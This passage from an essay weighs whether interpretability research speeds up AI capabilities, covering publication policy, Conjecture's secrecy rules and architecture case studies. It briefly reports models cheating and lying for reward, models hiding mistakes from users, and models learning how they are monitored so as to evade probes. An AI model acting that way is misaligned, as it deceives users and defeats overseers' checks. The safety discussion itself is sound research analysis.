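This is a strong argument for routine work, since another circuit of a familiar kind is surely not worth 100 capabilities papers. It is weaker for rare large insights. A finding that made training several times cheaper could easily pass that threshold, and Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to have most of the impact. Having 50,000 people looking for improvements also makes it more likely that one of them will notice a use for a published result, so $v$ may grow with $N$. Proportional growth may also be the wrong measure, because doubling a tiny field does not help much if a reliable scan would still take 20 years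 and dangerous models are two years away.

### The 2026 calls for limits

That last difficulty is one reason to try to slow capabilities as well as speed up understanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. According to Ball, Amodei thinks four areas would benefit from the time: interpretability, training models to behave well, better testing, and what he calls operational excellence, such as monitoring and secure test environments. Interpretability has a smaller part here than in the 2025 essay, where it was the main subject.

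In the November sequel, Amodei again gives interpretability a supporting role. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, and also on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He then proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He doesn't name interpretability in any of the five, although an auditor could use it.

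Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal the same month. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that companies compare their models by how well they predict text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_i ,$$

and a lower number means better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

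He therefore wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a definite milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Low-level interpretability, which the essay does not mention, might supply one, but another kind of monitor might do just as well. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

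If companies kept to such a limit, capability spillover from interpretability would matter less, because an insight that made training cheaper would bring them to the limit sooner but not past it. The protection would be incomplete because, as Pachocki points out, perplexity does not capture advances made after the first stage of training, including chain-of-thought reasoning.

The milestone would also give interpretability a new way to speed up capabilities. James Payor complained that companies use up whatever margin of understanding researchers create. Under Pachocki's plan they would do this by agreement, since reaching the milestone would allow them to build the next, more capable model. A demanding milestone would still leave everyone safer than they are now, but with a weak one, a modest advance in monitoring could lift a limit that was holding back much more dangerous systems.

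## The case for doing the research but limiting who sees it

Someone can value interpretability as safety research and still want to keep its most powerful findings from people who would use them to build more capable models. Nate Soares (2023) argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the field will have to limit access to such findings before it succeeds, because afterwards will be too late.

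### Which comes first

Soares has long publicly supported interpretability. He considers it some of the best research for improving humanity's chances, among the kinds that many people can do at once and in small steps. He also finds it entirely plausible that understanding modern AI better will greatly help capabilities researchers. If interpretability succeeds enough to matter, he expects it to "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", so it would have to go private some time before it could deliver the safety benefits.

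Lucius gives a reason to expect this order. He thinks that detecting deception properly may require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code and without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Anyone who could do that would probably also know how to improve on today's designs. But safety may not require that much understanding. A probe that catches most deceptive models would be very useful, and people could train one without knowing how to write a language model by hand. If partial tools are enough, the field could do a lot of good before it reached the dangerous insights.

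Soares did not want secrecy straight away. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. He accepts that sharing less slows research. He also grants that open publication could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of surviving it, though he suspects that it doesn't in practice. He thinks anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their insights to themselves should start with openly published capabilities work, long before turning to interpretability.

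He would like a network across organisations whose members share their findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to push capabilities forward. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post he adds that, with "magic coordination powers", he would make this network a large community and have the commitment last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

Letting the field grow in the open now makes it harder to close later, because more people have to agree, including academics who joined because the problems were interesting and never promised anything. A single group that keeps publishing can undo much of what the others achieve by keeping quiet. Soares also gives no test for when to close the field. Some people might see Cammarata's results from October 2026 as a sign that the time is near, while others, like Nanda, think they change little.

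Lucius therefore wants researchers to get used to confidentiality agreements early, some legally binding and others based on honour, so that they do not have to invent them when time is short. A commenter on Soares's post wanted central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter disliked how much this would slow research but had no better idea.

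### Choosing an audience for each result

Hobbhahn and Chan would decide whether to publish each result separately, so their proposal does not require the whole field to stop publishing at once. They begin with five reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on one another's work. Newcomers and people without connections never see documents shared only within small circles. A publication record gives researchers and organisations credibility with employers and funders. Conference papers attract people who did not know the field existed. And researchers who expect to publish take more care over their results, which other people can then criticise.

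Publication can also mean quite different things. Hobbhahn and Chan distinguish four levels, from the smallest readership to the largest:

1. The researchers send a private document to a few people whom they trust to keep it confidential.
2. They post the work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read but where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
3. They put a paper on a public preprint server, which academics will treat as research in a way that they seldom treat a blog post.
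4. They submit it to a conference, which brings the most academic credit and the most mixed readership.

Research can spread from one level to another. Nanda studied *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones. A Twitter thread about the work went viral, and it then circulated widely among academics.

Hobbhahn and Chan want a result to start at the first level if it has high potential to advance AI capabilities, and to be shared widely if that potential is low. Three hypothetical results show how this might work: a foundational insight, a detection method and another example of a familiar circuit. Hobbhahn and Chan rank these kinds of finding in that order, from most to least risky.

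Suppose a team discovers the rule that determines which features share neurons in a transformer. The rule makes it much easier to extract features from any model. It also lets the team design a small transformer that performs as well as an ordinary one with a third less computing power. This is a foundational insight, so the team would send it to a few trusted people and ask someone senior whether to share it more widely. Hobbhahn and Chan think that a method for extracting features is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers, so the team could perhaps release the extraction method and hold back the design, though a clever reader might still work out the design from the method.

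A second team trains a probe that detects when a model is hiding a mistake from its user. The team could reasonably publish a paper, because the probe doesn't point to a new architecture and does the most good if every developer adopts it. A third team traces how a small model matches a closing bracket to the opening one. It can submit this work to a conference without much thought, because the paper gives a student a publication and newcomers a worked example, and it seems unlikely to help anyone build a better model.

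It can be harder to tell which real results are safe to publish. The induction head was also a circuit in a small model, and someone who knew only that might have approved it for release. It turned out to matter to model designers because it was linked to in-context learning. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected that people would often learn only years after publication which insights had helped capabilities more than alignment.

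In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain (2023) say they think it is much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about the plans to make it a better planner. They also think that explanations meant for people are much safer than explanations meant for AI systems, which could use them to improve themselves. The second distinction is hard to maintain, because language models can also read explanations written for people. As Mckernon and Shovelain point out, GPT-4 had already explained the behaviour of individual neurons in GPT-2.

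They compare powerful insights to smallpox, which survives only as samples in a few very secure laboratories. They call the analogy imperfect. One important difference is that another researcher studying the same networks may have the same idea, whereas nobody can catch smallpox in the wild any more.

### Tests that leak and papers that stay public

Hobbhahn and Chan also worry that developers might train their models against a published test, though they consider this much less important than capability spillover. For example, a company that used the second team's probe as a training signal might end up with a model that still hid its mistakes, but in a way the probe missed. Hobbhahn and Chan would therefore keep some tests in reserve. The team could publish its method but withhold a few probes trained on different examples. So a result may need some secrecy even if it poses no capabilities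 risk.

Future models may also read the research. A model that can browse the internet could learn how people examine its activations and what they look for. Developers can filter what it sees, but Hobbhahn and Chan don't expect any filter to be perfect.

Publication is also very hard to reverse. Authors can delete a paper, but other people will have copies, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. This is a good reason for a team that is unsure to start with a small audience, since it can still publish later. But people who could have used the result for safety go without it for as long as the team waits, so the difficulty of reversing publication is a weaker reason to keep the audience small.

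### What secrecy would cost

A LessWrong user called 1a3orn, replying to Soares, thinks people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine someone solving interpretability with one big insight, which a small group could perhaps reach in private. But interpretability also produces tools, which get better because people use them. Thousands of people have improved PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, by complaining about it, correcting its documentation and rewriting parts of it. Secrecy would keep an interpretability library from improving in the same way, because most people couldn't use it alongside PyTorch.

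1a3orn accepts that such tools would probably increase capabilities. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn would still rather have capabilities six months further along and everyone able to look inside their models fairly easily than have neither the tools nor the speed-up.

That seems a reasonable trade over five years. If dangerous models were only two years away, six months would be a quarter of the remaining time, and the tools would have had much less time to improve. The comparison is also with a world that has no such tools, whereas Soares's network would have some, though with fewer users and more bugs. How much worse they would be depends on who does the useful work. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of a project's direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. If they are right, restricted sharing loses less than 1a3orn fears.

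Secrecy would also make recruiting harder. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that newcomers would avoid a field with no visible community, and that outsiders would assume the worst about one that suddenly went quiet. Another had found that many experienced academics consider the field's aims too ambitious and choose topics where they can publish more. Good public results might change their minds. The commenter who thought Anthropic's transformer-circuits papers were harmful to publish replied that such papers also attract people who want to build better architectures, and preferred invitation-only workshops. Such workshops would be a sensible way to recruit people the organisers already know about, but they would do little for talented students who are still unknown.

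Public evidence may also matter for policy. Another commenter suggested that interpretability might settle how difficult alignment is without making it easier. If alignment turned out to be very difficult, governments would have a better reason to act, but they would need to see the evidence. A finding that circulated only among people who already worried about AI would persuade few others, and independent experts could not check it.

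A commenter on Soares's post feared that if cautious researchers held back, the fastest progress would come from teams that like to share and believe that more capable models will be aligned automatically. Mckernon and Shovelain consider a similar worry, that leaving interpretability to commercial researchers would make the work more reckless. They suspect that commercial researchers already outnumber safety-minded ones so heavily that leaving the work to them would make little difference.

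Casper's rule of mostly avoiding work that is too risky to publish would spare researchers much of the trouble of running a secret network. He allows for exceptions, such as helping a cautious developer keep up with less cautious ones. He also says it may be especially important to publish methods that make neural networks more interpretable but worse at their task.

If Soares is right about the order of events, though, researchers who followed Casper's rule would stop just before the findings that make interpretability worth doing. And a team that accidentally found a better architecture while studying brackets would still have to decide whom to tell.

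### Conjecture's experiment

At least one organisation has tried restricted sharing. Conjecture was a London start-up that worked on AI alignment, including interpretability. In July 2022, within months of its founding, it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covered information that could speed up AI capabilities. An *infohazard* is information that does harm by spreading. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to its rules and partly in the hope that they would adopt similar ones.

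At Conjecture, every project was secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the individuals who knew about it. A private one was open to named groups, which could include other organisations. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret. Conjecture counted new techniques as hazards, as well as the news that it was interested in an existing technique for training networks faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. Employees who leaked deliberately would lose their jobs.

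The company explained with some arithmetic why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of keeping every secret, the probability that nobody leaks is

$$P(\text{no leak}) = p^n .$$

With 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. For Soares's large community, the same formula gives only about 13 per cent if there are 200 members, each 99 per cent reliable.

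Secrecy can be useful even if a finding eventually leaks, because keeping it private for a year may delay capabilities researchers' access to it by a year. Conjecture also noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so secrecy should be more practical if powerful AI is close.

Commenters quickly saw that the rules might slow the company down. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One commenter predicted that consulting the outsiders would take months, rather than the days the company expected. The same commenter thought that Connor Leahy, the chief executive and the coordinator with access to every secret, would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew everything, and suggested giving a second person full access. The requirement for unanimity also meant that the larger a secret project was,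 the more people could block its wider release.

In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that many people had praised the policy. But no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and as far as they knew only one had done so privately. Other companies had kept releasing more capable models, with no sign of slowing down.

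In the retrospective, Conjecture also called for more openness. Conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced the company that the field had learned a great deal from short experiments that nobody had written up. It promised to publish faster, even if that meant sharing some bad ideas, while keeping dangerous information private. Nanda strongly agreed in the comments. The two aims are compatible, and Conjecture did publish interpretability work, including a post on sparse autoencoders. But the retrospective suggests that much useful knowledge was staying private simply because writing it up was a chore.

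In 2023, critics complained that outsiders could not tell whether Conjecture's new and very ambitious research plan was promising, because the company withheld many of the details. They also worried that the secrecy policy gave Leahy too much power, since employees might not know about projects they would have objected to. They suggested showing the sensitive parts to a small group of trusted researchers, which was roughly the purpose of the policy's private level.

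Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down. There is no good reason to blame the policy for this. There is also little way to tell whether the policy prevented any harm, because outsiders can't examine a result that stays secret, and a leaked result may look like someone else's discovery. Conjecture said its early research had produced no new method for making networks more interpretable, so the policy may never have had a major interpretability insight to protect. No organisation seems to have built the wider network that Soares wanted, at least in public.

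### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has argued for openness about what models can do, which is a separate question from how they do it. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Many people worried that publishing such tests, especially tests of models acting as agents, would encourage companies to invest more in AI.

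Christiano agreed that sharing might speed up AI development. But he thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He believed realistic improvements in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

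Part of his reasoning was that progress now can use up progress that would otherwise come later. If a company makes an easy improvement today, it cannot make the same improvement next year. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now gives back $c$ days later, and that a later day is worth $v$ times as much for safety as a day now. The net gain, measured in present days, is

$$cv - 1 .$$

For progress on agents, Christiano guessed that $c$ was about 0.5 and $v$ about 2, which gives zero. He had sympathy for values of $c$ from 0 to 0.9, so with the same $v$ the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

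Some of this applies to interpretability. A better way to train models also only has to be discovered once, and Christiano guessed that when software progress in general speeds up, it slows somewhat later. But he thought acceleration would do little harm partly because test results mostly inform outsiders, while the people pushing progress fastest already have a good sense of what models can do. A discovery about superposition would be new to those people too, and they are best placed to use it. His argument therefore applies much better to a probe that catches a model hiding its mistakes than to research that makes transformers more efficient.

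Christiano has since become far more worried. In 2023 he thought agents might become about as useful as people before developers saw any serious *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. In lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and thinks developers should probably slow down now, whereas in 2023 he was ambivalent about many forms of pause.

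He does not seem to have given up on openness, since his proposed remedies include transparency. His new view of slowing down also fits his old reasoning better than it may appear. Speeding up was tolerable in 2023 because it might gain time later, when time would be worth more. If the dangerous period has now begun, a day today may be worth as much as a day next year. With $v$ at 1 and $c$ still at 0.5, each day of acceleration loses half a day, and publishing an insight that helps companies train better models becomes harder to justify.

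## How far interpretability has made models more capable

For a long time, capability spillover from interpretability was only a prediction. Then two new language model designs, H3 in late 2022 and Hyena in early 2023, openly built on the discovery of induction heads, which gave people who worried about spillover examples to cite. Others have since added more cases, many involving odd patterns in attention. Each case includes a finding about the inside of a network and something that was built, but the finding did not always lead to what was built. It is even harder to tell whether the gain would have come without the finding.

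### H3

A *state space model* avoids the heavy computation that attention needs on long texts by keeping a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token. In 2022 such models were poor at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

Fu and colleagues gave very small models two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall task, the string lists pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and the model must give the number paired with one of the letters. They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that abilities like these explain most in-context learning. Attention solved both perfectly. Gated State Spaces (GSS), an existing state space model, scored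 78 per cent on recall, where guessing gives 25, and 6.8 per cent on the induction task, where guessing gives 5.

From these failures the team inferred that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came just after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. Like attention, it first turns its input into three lists, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Its output is

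$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shift part holds the last few tokens, so when the layer reaches "2" it can register that the token before was "a". The inner multiplication then lets "2" through to the diagonal part, which can store it for the rest of the text. When "a" comes up again, the multiplication by $Q$ releases the stored "2". An induction head does much the same job with different machinery.

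H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly. The team then trained models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web pages and measured their perplexity (lower is better). They also tried hybrids, in which two of the twelve layers kept standard attention.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the transformer, a large gain from a diagnosis that two toy tasks made possible. In the hybrids, H3 led GSS by only 0.2 points. Two attention layers could apparently do most of the recall that GSS lacked, and a designer who knew nothing about induction heads could have added them.

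The paper also reports that a hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. Interpretability contributed little to this speed. State space models already generated text quickly before H3, because they carry forward a summary of the earlier text. Much of the training speed came from a new way of running the calculations on graphics chips.

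The team might have found the fault without Olsson and colleagues' work, since the recall task dates from 2016. But the newer induction task made the fault much harder to miss, because GSS did hardly better than chance on it, compared with a mediocre result on recall.

### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took this approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They cited the induction-head work as part of the evidence that attention uses only a small part of its computational capacity to process language, so a method that needs less computation might work as well. They describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The tests covered counting and arithmetic as well as recall and induction, and the team made them harder by using longer texts and larger vocabularies. On texts of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right answer 97 per cent of the time and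 H3 less than 1 per cent.

Poli and colleagues found that the designs they compared ranked in the same order on these tasks as on real text. If that holds more widely, the tasks may be the most valuable thing they got from interpretability, because a team can use them to screen designs with very little compute.

The gains on real text were modest. With 355 million weights, Hyena nearly matched a transformer (perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) while using 18 per cent less computation in training, rounded up to 20 in the paper. At the smaller size that the team tested, there was no saving. Hyena ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was no faster below about 4,000. The saving in training comes from the attention step alone. That step takes up more of the computation as texts get longer and less as the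 network gets wider, so a very wide model trained on short texts would save much less than 18 per cent. The team tested no language model with more than a billion weights.

### What became of them

One person on LessWrong presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had so far been mostly theoretical. A commenter replied that authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as the commenter knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter cited Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human insights built in. There were a few exceptions, such as better ways of encoding a token's position.

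The commenter still thought that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. In another exchange on the site, a sceptic asked for one substantial advance that the study of networks' internals had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, provided it worked as described in the paper.

Neither H3 nor Hyena has replaced the transformer, but related designs have found uses. Mamba, a 2023 state space design that Tri Dao of the H3 team co-developed, uses part of H3's layout. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Judging by the perplexities above, H3's particular insight adds least in such hybrids, though Mamba differs from H3 in other ways that may matter more. Descendants of Hyena have done well as models of DNA, where a sequence can run to hundreds of thousands of letters. The companies with the strongest closed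 models do not disclose what layers those models use.

This is a case of spillover that can be traced from a circuit to a test to a design. Based on public information, the benefit to leading language models looks small.

### Attention sinks and outliers

An attention head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in shares that must add up to 1. When nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the attention still has to go somewhere, and in trained models it usually goes to the first token, whatever that is. Researchers call this an *attention sink*.

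Dropping the oldest tokens in a long conversation saves memory, but it also removes the sink. The heads then have to put their spare attention on tokens that matter, and the quality of the text collapses. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks", the 2023 paper that named the sink, showed that keeping the first few tokens along with the most recent ones largely prevents this, with no retraining. The model still forgets whatever was in the middle, so this method reduces the memory needed for long conversations but does not make the model better at using them.

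*Outlier activations* are a few numbers inside a network that are far larger than the rest. They make the network harder to compress, because compression often means storing each activation as one of about 255 evenly spaced values. If a layer's activations all lie between −1 and 1, the spacing is about 0.008, which is fine enough for most purposes. If one of them is 100, the values have to cover −100 to 100, so the spacing grows to about 0.8 and nearly every other activation in the layer rounds to −0.8, 0 or 0.8. Once engineers know where the outliers are, they can store them precisely and compress the rest.

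Both findings are useful, and both came from looking at activations. But somebody would probably have found the same things soon anyway, because people who try to shorten a model's memory or round its numbers notice at once that something has gone wrong, and they have a commercial reason to find the cause. Much of this research also aimed at efficiency. It shows that studying a network's internals can be commercially useful, which is relevant to why companies might fund it, but it is poor evidence about what happens when a safety team does the studying.

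### Gated attention

The best-documented advance in this area comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier design, which used a gate to choose between several "experts" within attention, kept most of its benefit with only one expert. This suggested that the gate itself was helping, since it had nothing to choose between.

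They therefore tried gates in ordinary attention. If $Y$ is the result of the attention step and $X$ is the layer's input, the gated result is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the function $\sigma$ squeezes every number to between 0 and 1. A head can thus turn its own output down when it has nothing useful to add. The team compared more than 30 variants, with the gate in different places and of different kinds.

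In a model with 15 billion weights, the best variant lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8 per cent. A simpler gate that added only 1.6 million weights lowered perplexity to 5.79, while adding 400 million weights as extra experts lowered it only to 5.96. The gate added less than 2 per cent to the running time. It also let the team train at higher learning rates, including one at which training the ordinary model broke down. In a model with 1.7 billion weights that trained on far more text, perplexity fell only from 6.18 to 6.13.

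Qiu and colleagues examined the models' internals and found that the ordinary model put 46.7 per cent of its attention on the first token, while the gated model put 4.8 per cent there. Presumably a head that can close its own gate no longer needs the first token as an attention sink. The gated models also performed much better on texts longer than those they were trained on. Alibaba has since built the gate into released models, including Qwen3-Next in September 2025.

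This gain came from trial and error rather than interpretability. The team tested variants, found that the gate worked best, and then looked inside the model to explain why. They knew from earlier work on sinks to look for the strange internal pattern that the gate removes, and their explanation may well help the next designer.

### What counts as interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts counts nearly all of this as interpretability and adds other examples. The oldest is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier's outputs to find a better classifier. He also cites work on how transformers keep track of word order. Early models gave each position in the text its own fixed code, and researchers who studied the limits of this scheme developed others that helped make it possible for today's models to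 process very long texts. Potts thinks this answers the Bitter Lesson, because the researchers used analysis to find what was failing rather than building human knowledge into the model.

Far fewer cases meet a narrower definition, under which the research has to explain how a network's weights, activations or circuits produce its outputs, and the explanation has to come before the improvement.

| Case | What researchers examined | How the improvement came about | Does it pass the narrow definition? |
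|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Induction heads | The circuit suggested tests, and the tests guided the design | Yes |
| Attention sinks | Where heads put their attention | A fault led to measurements and then to a fix | Probably |
| Outlier activations | The size of single activations | Engineers located the large values and stored them separately | Barely, since the fix needs no account of what the values do |
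| Gated attention | Attention and gate values | The design came first and the explanation later | No |
| Position codes | Mostly how models behave on long texts | Analysis and trial went together | Mostly not |

Both defenders and critics of interpretability have reasons to switch between the broad and narrow definitions. Defenders can use the broad one to show that the field is productive when they want funding, and the narrow one to show that it has hardly touched capabilities when they want to calm fears about spillover. Critics may be tempted to use the broad definition to blame the field for better position codes, and the narrow one to deny it credit for safety methods, but they cannot fairly do so when those methods came from an equally informal look inside a model.

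The narrow definition seems better for deciding whether labs should do this research, because nobody proposes that engineers stop investigating why their models break. If the labs closed their interpretability teams, work on outliers would continue, because people who compress models need it.

### Where most of the progress came from

According to an influential estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

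They could account for most of the rest only by looking at larger scales, where two changes stood out. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Of a total gain of 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, they credit the first change with a factor of 352 and the second with 3.7. Because such gains multiply, logarithms give each change's share:

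$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88 .$$

Low-level interpretability as it exists today produced neither of these changes. The transformer dates from 2017, more than four years before Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits. Researchers found the better balance by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results.

Hyena's saving looks small on this scale. Cutting computation by 18 per cent makes training about 1.21 times as efficient. If efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000 over eleven years, a gain of that size amounts to

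$$\frac{\ln 1.21}{(\ln 22{,}000)/11} \approx 0.21 \text{ years},$$

or about eleven weeks of progress at the average pace. Some researchers think the 22,000 is about ten times too high, in which case progress was slower and the same saving is worth about fourteen weeks. This assumes that the saving would have held in large models and that every developer would have adopted it. Neither seems to have happened. Eleven weeks would still not be trivial to someone who expects dangerous models within two years.

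Small experiments can also mislead. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses inventions of this kind, which do little good or even harm in small models but help a lot in large ones. A university group could therefore try an idea from interpretability, see no benefit and drop it, while a frontier lab found the same idea very valuable. An idea that works well in a small model may also do nothing in a large one.

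Changes to the model explain only part of the progress in capability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the small scale they could afford, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that work on models was still important, mainly because it let developers train much larger ones without the process breaking down. They also note the view that researchers can find many of the improvements in data simply by training on different text and seeing what works.

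In recent years many of the gains in capability have come after the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well Anthropic's models predicted text before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well. However, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. It gives similar figures for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o and o3 differed by only 0.002 in log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, but scored 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to models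 that reason before they answer.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, not only to more computing power (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than outsiders assumed. If interpretability is a good source of ideas for better algorithms, its spillover into capabilities matters much more than it would if progress came only from buying more chips.

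But researchers can find better algorithms by trial and error as well as by understanding. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that progress in AI software "comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work". Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress depends on the amount of research labour $L$ and the computing power available for experiments $C$:

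$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45} .$$

Interpretability could also speed up progress without leading to a new architecture. Suppose probes let a lab recognise failing experiments early, so that it gets twice as many useful experiments out of the same chips. By the formula, progress would then be $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times as fast. There is no public evidence of an effect that large, but estimates like Gundlach and colleagues' would not reveal one, because they break progress down by what changed in the model, not by how researchers thought of the change or how quickly they tested it.

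### Crediting a single insight

When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from each improvement, they got a factor of 21.7. A model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM they started from. Crediting each improvement with the gain it brings by itself would therefore give a total nearly three times the actual gain.

The opposite also happens, when several inventions are of little use until somebody combines them. H3 needed earlier state space models, a form of attention that takes less compute and inspired its layout, a fast way to run it on existing chips, and the tests. Without any one of these the result is much worse, so each could be given most of the credit. But how much an invention helps depends on what it is combined with, since the same redesign lowered perplexity by 3.0 points in one kind of model and by 0.2 in the hybrids.

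Estimating how much sooner an advance came because of an insight avoids some of this trouble, but it still requires guessing when the advance would have come otherwise. People who play down spillover usually guess weeks or months later. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, mentions a "long history of simple insights being missed for years" in deep learning, which is a reason to doubt such short estimates. The gate in Qwen's attention layers fits this description. LSTMs had gates in 1997 and transformers have existed since 2017, but nobody compared ways of gating ordinary attention so thoroughly until 2025. If the right explanation of attention sinks had led someone to the gate in 2023, interpretability might have brought it forward by two years.

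That argument is getting weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. Pachocki thinks they could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, much as they recently did in mathematics. Simple insights would then be found soon anyway, so an interpretability paper that revealed one would speed up its discovery by less.

### What labs do not publish

H3 and Hyena came mainly from universities, where researchers gain by publishing and by explaining where their ideas came from. They may even gain by overstating the role of a scientific discovery, because a design that follows from one makes a better paper than a design found through a long search. A frontier lab that used an interpretability result to train a better model would have good reasons not to disclose it.

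Anthropic recently let the evaluator METR study how fast its research was speeding up, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its researchers guessed that the speed-up came mostly from AI itself. But Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published version. McCandlish said that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's article of the same title (2026). Nothing in this suggests that interpretability contributed, but the public would not know if it had.

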